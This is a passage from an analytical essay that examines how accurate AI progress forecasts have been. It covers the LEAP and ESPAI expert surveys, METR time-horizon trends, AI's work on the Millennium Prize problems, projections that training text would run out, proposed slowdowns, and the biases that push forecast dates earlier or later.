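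LEAP has two advantages over ESPAI. The organisers ask the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results reflects changes of mind and not a different set of respondents. For many quantities they also ask each person for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, which lets them separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Across all such questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average.

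Several of the panel's forecasts about what AI can do have already proved too low. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

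The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, produced a similar result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model from the AI company Anthropic that reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

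The year-end figure will probably be well above the forecasts. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons at a 50% success rate were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. A model's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon, so the two are not directly comparable. But if the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate since May, it is now far above 3.5 hours. The panel's forecasts for when the 80% horizon will reach eight hours, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, also look too late.

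In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks that don't require physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047.

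The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall odds are even when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which suggests about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel raised its ratings of how important AI would be by 2040. Members used a ten-point scale that compares AI with earlier technologies, where 7 is a technology like the credit card and 8 is one like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of those who answered twice stayed within one point of their earlier rating, so these are modest revisions after nine months in which AI often progressed faster than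 they expected.

### A misreported percentage

In the first LEAP results, published in November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The average expert supposedly gave slow progress a 28% chance.

The question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, so the panel had not given those probabilities. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but may think there is almost no chance of rapid progress. Someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will, would also answer 23%, and does give rapid progress a 23% chance. The average answer doesn't show which of these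 views people held.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out, and the institute changed its text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the forum post that announced the panel, records the new wording. The institute avoided the problem in its 2026 question on AGI by asking for an actual probability.

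### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the estimates of 277 experts.

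| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

AI did this twice in the following 14 months. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Within 88 hours they had proved that the equations sometimes break down. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

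The institute will nevertheless record the 10% forecast as a forecast of something that did not happen. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that at least two years have passed since a recognised outlet published the solution, and that mathematicians generally accept it. A proof from 2026 can't meet the two-year condition before the second half of 2028. Mayland had noticed this and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

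The rules make the median of 10% hard to interpret. Many of the panelists with low forecasts mentioned the two-year wait, so little can be inferred from their forecasts about how soon they expected a proof. Others gave reasons that the events of 2026 have contradicted. Some argued that language models could not produce the "deep conceptual breakthroughs" required, and some relied on the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

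Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might solve it within a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and missed the date by only a few months, though a rival company solved it first. Mayland, who called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast, was surprised that other panelists had not given it more weight.

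One success that the panel had given a 10% chance would not prove the panel wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. But two companies solved two different problems less than three months apart, so luck is a poor explanation. The forecast for 2030 is still formally open. The Clay Institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, so a similar delay could still make the panel's 20% look right.

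Forecasters outside the panel did not all expect this either. In November 2025, the 230 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%. That figure measures something different, because the question covers only who solves the next problem and not when. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035.

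Whether the AI worked independently in the Navier–Stokes case is debatable. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. According to Quanta Magazine, results by human mathematicians from 2013 onwards led to the suspicion that the equations could break down. The LEAP question avoids this difficulty by counting substantial help from AI, provided that a panel of five mathematicians agrees the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without it.

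### Forecasts that were accurate or too early

Short-range forecasts of benchmark scores have sometimes been accurate. At the end of 2024, the group AI Digest invited anyone interested to forecast the state of AI a year later, and several hundred people took part. Their median forecasts for benchmark scores were about right, a little high on some tests and a little low on others. They underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI, expecting many more Americans to name it as the country's most important problem than did so. The participants were volunteers interested in AI, not a sample of AI researchers, so their accuracy is better evidence about people who follow AI closely than about ESPAI's respondents.

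Forecasts that depend on machines working in the physical world have tended to be too early. The laundry forecast is one example. In another, the 2016 ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person by 2027, but at the end of 2026 human drivers still carry almost all road freight. The 2022 and 2023 respondents had already given later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants.

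The LEAP panel may be making the same mistake about driverless taxis. In 2025 the median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. Their share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, when Waymo, the leading operator, was giving roughly 150,000 rides a week. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company was giving more than half a million a week in November 2026. In proportion, that is a little under 1% of trips. Other companies would add to that, but the share would still have to grow about eightfold within a year or so to reach 7.3%.

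Mayland's forecast for the same question looks much closer. He noticed that the share had been doubling every year and carried this forward, which gives

0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% in 2027

and, after three more doublings, 17.3% in 2030. He thought that other panelists had paid too little attention to permits, manufacturing and the slow process of opening one city after another. A year of flat growth would throw his own figure off badly, he added, and a serious accident could cause one. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them had driven into a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

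## Do the same errors affect AI timeline surveys, and in which direction?

The errors that spoiled earlier forecasts also occur among AI forecasters, but they don't all push dates in the same direction. People who expect linear progress when ability is growing exponentially give dates that are too late, while those who treat a software benchmark as a measure of all work give dates that are too early. Ignoring adaptation can make dates too late, because researchers find ways around obstacles, or too early, because governments and companies may decide to slow down.

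### Steady progress and doubling

Most of the debate about AI timelines now concerns the growth of METR's 50% time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold each year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6)). The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) and a working year (about 2,000 hours).

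| Assumption | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain of 1.3 hours a month, the average since March 2025 | Late 2035 | About 2153 |
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's original estimate | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |

The steady gain is a rough figure because METR changed its set of tasks between the two dates. But if the doubling continues, anyone who extrapolates linearly will clearly forecast dates that are far too late.

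In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implied a doubling every seven months, METR's estimate before the trend sped up. But the same experts didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which implied a doubling every 21 to 23 months. Even a straight line through their first two numbers would reach eight hours sooner, in about September 2028. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

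In the 2023 ESPAI, extending the past progress of respondents' own research areas at a constant pace gives a date of 2042 for human-level AI, five years earlier than their combined answer to the direct question. In both surveys, experts seem to have expected progress to slow down.

It can be reasonable to expect a slowdown, since growth in American energy use did slow after 1973. For AI, the post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gave a specific reason to expect one. It estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The post argued that companies could expand this kind of training very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but not once it used a large share. By November 2026 the horizon was still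 growing about tenfold a year, though the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

People who follow the trend closely have made errors in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled thinking that an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible. The horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 historically, but it did not jump to eight hours.

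Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported making the opposite error. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth. Within weeks a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original 24, though the match is loose because METR had introduced harder tasks by then. Cotra may have been too quick to disown the forecast, especially since the 12-hour measurement had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

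### From software tasks to all work

METR's trend covers tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. Forecasters who use it to date human-level AI must assume that other work follows the same trend. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share the graph and suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR itself is more cautious. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises its tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On evaluation design, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Two such ratings are not enough to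 calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Results inside AI companies are also well below the benchmark trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to models. Naam estimated each model's time horizon on METR's scale from its results on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimate was 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed on real work and 41 times the one Google observed.

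How much a gap of this size delays human-level AI depends on whether the gap is growing. If horizons on real work double as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months. Naam puts OpenAI's real-work horizon at about 12 minutes and found that it grew much more slowly than METR's between June and October 2026. From 12 minutes, the horizon would reach a working month at 80% success in about 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in about 2036 if it doubled once a year. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which rate is closer. Critics have objected that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead.

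The METR graph is statistically sturdier than this dispute might suggest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at the current pace that shifts a date by only about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's most skilled testers worked on the hardest tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

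A more basic problem is that doublings of the time horizon are not all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human completion times with difficulty for AI on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the graph probably overstates progress in those years, but this does not explain the fast growth since then.

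*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) takes the objection further. It argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of ability, the way a degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. On this view, "exponential" describes the measure and not the ability behind it. The argument counts equally against claims that progress is slowing.

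The forecasters who rely most on the METR trend have been too early so far, but not by much. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might become superhuman, with 2027 as the single most likely year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At 75%, the same progress takes a third longer than forecast. The LEAP experts made a larger error on programming problems, in the opposite direction.

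That comparison is a little unfair to LEAP, because the test was tiny. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the winning score of 33% was five problems out of 15, and earlier models had together already solved three.

### The text that was going to run out

In 2022 AI had a scarcity forecast of its own. Language models learn by predicting text that people have written, and the amount of such text is limited. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected when developers would have used it all:

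1. They estimated the stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully filtered web pages, at 9 trillion words, growing by 4 or 5% a year.
2. The largest training sets held 2 trillion words and were doubling in size about every 16 months.
3. They looked for the date when a training set would be as large as the stock.

With D for the largest training set, S for the stock, and g and h for their yearly growth rates, the time left is

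T = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ (g − h)

Here ln(9 ÷ 2) is 1.50, g is about 0.53 and h is about 0.04, so high-quality text would run out 3.1 years after October 2022, in late 2025. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that it would probably run out before 2026.

The calculation resembles the one for copper in *The Limits to Growth*, and its estimate of the stock failed in the same way. In 2024 Meta trained its model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or about 11 trillion words. That was more than the entire estimated stock, and text had not run out. Developers had found that well-filtered ordinary web pages worked about as well as books and papers, and that models could learn from the same text several times. In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the useful stock more than 30-fold, to about 400 trillion tokens. The median date for using it up moved only to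 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032, because exponential growth would use up even an enormous addition within a few years, as with copper.

Text also differs from copper in that training a model on it does not use it up. A shortage of new text for ever larger models would slow one route to improvement, but developers would keep what they already have.

Developers have since relied more on other methods. In coding and mathematics, a program can check a model's answers, so models can generate their own practice material by trying problems repeatedly. Villalobos and colleagues listed this option in 2024, alongside video and images, private messages, and methods that learn more from the same data. They also calculated that 10 million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages, which they judged uneconomical.

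The pattern is similar for computing power. The 2024 projection was that text would run out when the largest training runs used about 5 × 10^28 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 (under 1/500 as many), and that better algorithms had produced most of the recent progress.

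Anyone who in 2022 expected a shortage of text to stall AI was therefore too pessimistic about the years since, although the 2028 date could still prove right. It's much less clear how many survey respondents expected a stall. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect one. Even in 2022 they noted that machine-made text could make the supply almost unlimited, and in 2024 they thought developers would probably overcome the shortage. They were much more careful than the famine forecasters of the 1960s to say what could make their projection wrong.

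Developers got around the shortage by having models practise on tasks that can be checked automatically, which also helps explain why AI forecasts have missed in opposite directions. This method works well for mathematics and code, where progress came sooner than experts expected, and badly where success is hard to define or slow to appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other work may not have seen the same gains.

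### A deliberate slowdown

Oil companies and farmers responded to scarcity by producing more. Societies that fear AI might respond by developing it more slowly, in which case a forecast that leaves this out would be too early.

In the second half of 2026, several people with the power to slow AI development proposed doing so. In September, after the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI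 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

These proposals would delay AI by very different amounts. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months, and a 90-day wait adds three months to each cycle. Four generations would then take 36 months instead of 24. The delay would be at most those 12 months, since researchers could keep working with the older model during each wait. A rule like this could make a forecast for 2028 a year too early, but it would make little difference to a forecast for 2047. An agreed limit on AI's abilities could postpone human-level AI indefinitely.

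In early December 2026, all of this was still only proposed. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, and Kaplan replied that companies could easily game such a measure. Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Past expert forecasts offer little guidance on how likely a slowdown is. Governments did phase out the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but those were minor products with substitutes.

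Chip controls have already taken effect, but they mainly slow the companies that are behind. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expected to make major releases half as often if it lost this access entirely. Survey respondents estimate when the first human-level system will exist anywhere, so the rule affects their answers only if a Chinese company would otherwise have built one first.

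Electricity could also hold AI back. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that American grids were already struggling to meet demand from data centres, and that new power lines often take many years. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, against 36 in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The International Energy Agency's projections ranged from 62 to 108 gigawatts. Even the lowest figure implies 70% growth in six years, so neither group expected power to stop the expansion, though a shortage could still slow it.

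Many AI forecasts assume no slowdown. ESPAI respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A pause would not refute these forecasts, but they would have misled anyone who read them as calendar dates, just as US Energy Information Administration projections mislead readers when energy laws change. The LEAP question about AGI has no such condition, so its answers should already allow for pauses, if panelists thought of them.

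### Who is in the sample?

People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to study it, work on it and write forecasts about it. The forecasts below concern different milestones, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Group | How people came to be in it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Published at leading AI venues; 15% replied | Even odds of human-level AI by 2047 |
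| LEAP experts, 2026 | Invited as scientists, economists, company staff or policy specialists | AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Accurate in past tournaments | AGI in 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Six authors of a post about AI timelines | AI better than the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | Run leading AI companies | AGI within five years |

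Forecasts in LEAP vary little by profession, and experts and superforecasters also rate AI's importance by 2040 similarly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, and superforecasters gave 34%. For an impact on the scale of agriculture, the figures were 24% and 23%.

The gap is between these broad panels and the small groups who chose the subject. Selection could explain it, but so could knowledge. Among XPT participants, AI specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the four results that happened, so being close to the field helped there. *AI 2027* was written by people even closer to the field, and its forecasts were too early.

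A pilot study shows how much survey results can depend on who counts as an expert. Soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from eight experts and ten superforecasters. The organisers invited the experts for their technical research in AI or their experience in forecasting it. All eight had some forecasting experience, and one had a doctorate in computer science. Both groups estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would gain as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as it had in the six years to 2024. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

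When both groups imagined that AI had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, their forecasts were close, at 20.5% and 18%. They disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme outcomes, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and imagining faster progress did not close the gap. These numbers are fragile because there were only 18 participants, but they suggest that once people accept the same evidence, the choice of whom to survey affects forecasts of what AI will do to society more than forecasts of how fast it will progress.

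Conference authors are selected in a different way. They know their specialism, but few have thought much about when machines will match people. There is no obvious reason this should make their dates too early or too late, but it makes their answers more sensitive to the wording of the question.

### Do forecasters follow the evidence or each other?

When AI forecasters revise together, their stated reasons can help to show whether they are copying one another.

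In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its date for an "automated coder" earlier by more than a year. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four main reasons. Three came from METR's benchmark: a new version, results for new models, and a faster doubling time. The fourth was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, had lowered the horizon an automated coder would need from three working years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his estimate of four months per doubling.

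Others can check these reasons, and the group has not always revised in the same direction. Two months earlier, it graded *AI 2027* and found that events were running behind the scenario. But a forecast that uses METR's data as its main input is not independent evidence for METR's trend.

The next revision is harder to check. On 5 November METR published an estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had historically, though anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Within five days the AI Futures Project's six authors all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They use the term for the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best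 human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So the people who revised their forecasts were relying on METR's judgement of evidence they could not see.

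Revising a forecast to follow METR's estimate can be reasonable, since METR had access that outsiders lacked. But such revisions add very little independent support to the estimate. The oil forecasters of 1981 at least started from a price that anyone could look up. A cluster of 2027 forecasts in late 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests, and if METR misread the evidence, the forecasts will all be too early.

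LEAP gives a better picture of gradual revision. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be as important as electricity by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. The models of that period had beaten the panel's forecasts, so its members had good reason to change their views. They answer separately, so they are less likely to herd than bloggers who read each other's posts, but they could still herd because they read many of the same posts.

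### Incentives

Heads of AI companies gain from predicting that human-level AI is near, because the prediction attracts investors and staff and makes their products seem important. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan for slower development "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written with the leading companies would protect them from rivals. Researchers who work on AI's dangers also get more attention and funding if the danger seems close. Neither motive proves that a forecast is wrong. The company heads have asked for restrictions that could cost their firms money, which is at least some evidence that they believe what they say.

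University researchers have reasons to name later dates. They remember the failed predictions that their field's founders made in the 1960s. A forecast of 2028 may make them look foolish within two years, but if they say 2060, they will probably have retired before anyone can call the date too early. If human-level AI arrives sooner, most of their colleagues will have been wrong too.

Anonymous surveys should weaken both incentives, because no respondent gains or loses a reputation from one answer among thousands. This may partly explain why the heads of AI companies give much earlier dates than panels that include their own staff. Nobody has measured the effect of anonymity, however, which would require comparing the same people's public and anonymous forecasts for the same milestone.

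### Endpoints and wording

Anyone could check a forecast of the oil price in 2000 against a published number, but no such figure exists for human-level AI, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether it has arrived. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the LEAP question gives two definitions of AGI. A footnote describes it as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than the main text's nine out of ten professionals, so a journalist could quote either definition next to the same date.

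The LEAP date is also the date when panelists would agree that AGI has arrived. Agreement tends to lag behind ability because people raise their standards as machines improve. When a chatbot reached the RAND panel's landmark IQ score on verbal questions in 2023, few people concluded that human-level intelligence had arrived. The date of agreement will probably be later than the date when a 2025 observer would have called the same system AGI.

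Strict definitions have a similar effect on readers. Because ESPAI's human-level milestone covers every task, a few physical tasks that are hard to automate can delay it for years. By then AI may already have transformed research, office work or war. The 2047 date is therefore too late to use for deciding when to prepare for those changes, even if the forecast is perfect.

Dependence on wording is the best-tested flaw in AI surveys, because AI Impacts assigned versions of its questions at random. In the 2023 round of its survey, ESPAI, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 69 years. Mineral forecasters also disagreed widely, but rephrasing the question could hardly have moved their dates that far, because nobody doubted what a ton of copper was.

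### Direction and evidence by cause

| Cause | Effect on dates | Strength of the evidence | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting progress to slow down | Too late | Strong for benchmarks and mathematics, unknown for human-level AI | LEAP's forecasts of METR's horizon, scored at the end of 2026 and 2030 |
| Extending software trends to all work | Too early | Moderate: company data and METR's judgement tasks lag behind the trend | Whether horizons on tasks set by companies' staff grow as fast as METR's |
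| Assuming that a bottleneck will hold | Too late | Strong that developers got round the shortage of text, weak that survey respondents had counted on it | Respondents' written reasons, compared with what happened to each bottleneck |
| Leaving out a deliberate slowdown | Too early as a calendar date | Weak so far, because the main limits are only proposals | A waiting period or ceiling that binds the leading companies |
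| Relying on the same source | Either way; towards earlier dates in November 2026 | Moderate: several forecasters revised on one partly redacted report | Publication of the redacted evidence, and estimates by people who have not read METR's |
| Selection into the sample | Earlier in groups that chose the subject | Moderate: large gaps between groups, but knowledge may explain some | Scores for all the groups on identical short-range questions |
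| Incentives | Earlier for company heads, later for academics | Weak | The same people's public and anonymous answers |
| Vague or very strict endpoint | Later than many of the effects readers care about | Moderate | Separate dates for research, office work and physical work |
| Question wording | Either way, by decades | Strong, from random assignment | Answers to both versions from the same people, with a chance to reconcile them |

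## How much should the old failures lower confidence in an AI forecast?

Commentators often answer warnings about AI with a list of older warnings that failed. In September 2026 a former Anthropic employee wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An editorial on an American opinion site, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), compared that warning with Ehrlich's famine forecast. It also cited President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. The editors wrote that they would be worried about AI "if we hadn't heard countless predictions" from experts before. A newspaper column, The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), calls the end of the world one of humanity's oldest catch cries. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from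 its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball says that people who work in AI have mostly been wrong in their predictions.

Some of the usual examples are poor. Carter, for instance, was projecting what would happen if oil use kept growing by 5% a year, and that growth stopped. But the argument has a much stronger form. Alarming forecasts attract more attention than reassuring ones, and a forecaster who raises a false alarm seldom suffers for it. Specialists can usually see a danger more clearly than its remedies, because the danger already exists and someone still has to invent the remedies. If so, the public will hear experts predict disaster in most decades, whether or not one is coming, so hearing it from AI experts tells people very little.

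The political scientist John Mueller gives a longer list of failed forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), including the historian Arnold Toynbee's expectation of ever larger wars and Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. He also points out that AI forecasters are harder to refute than Morgenthau was, because they give extinction a 10% chance within a decade and can say that "they were 90 percent right" if nothing happens.

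A short calculation supports Mueller's point. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance this decade, another gives it 0.1%, and a reader trusts them equally. The first forecaster gave a safe decade a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so if the decade passes safely, the reader should put 47% of their trust in the first and 53% in the second, a small shift from 50% each. But for the same reason, the safe years so far are almost no evidence against forecasters who give extinction a 10% chance.

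### What the lists leave out

A list of failed warnings contains only failures because a warning has to fail to get on it. Some warnings came true:

- In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that almost every car would be using it before the public noticed. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. In the late 1970s American children had, on average, more than four times as much lead in their blood as the level at which health officials now recommend action.
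- In 2002 a New Orleans newspaper, The Times-Picayune, described how a strong hurricane could flood the city, with a feared death toll in the tens of thousands. Hurricane Katrina flooded it three years later and killed more than 1,300 people, so the warning was right about the flood and too high about the deaths.
- In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's likely range in 2021 was 2.5 to 4 °C.

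The 1979 panel resembles a survey of AI researchers more than Ehrlich's book does, because its members were specialists answering a question in their own field.

Other disasters did not happen, or killed fewer people, because somebody acted. The ozone layer is the best-known case. Scientists also warned that sulphur from power stations was acidifying lakes and killing fish. The US Congress capped the emissions in 1990. They have since fallen by more than 90%, and many lakes are recovering. In 1991 Filipino and American volcanologists warned that Mount Pinatubo might erupt, and the authorities moved tens of thousands of people away before the eruption. The US Geological Survey estimates that this saved at least 5,000 lives. Nobody calls the Pinatubo warning a false alarm, because the evacuation could not prevent the eruption and everyone saw it happen.

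Some cases are hard to classify. In the 1990s engineers warned that computers storing the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But countries that had done much less also had few problems, so the warning was probably useful but exaggerated.

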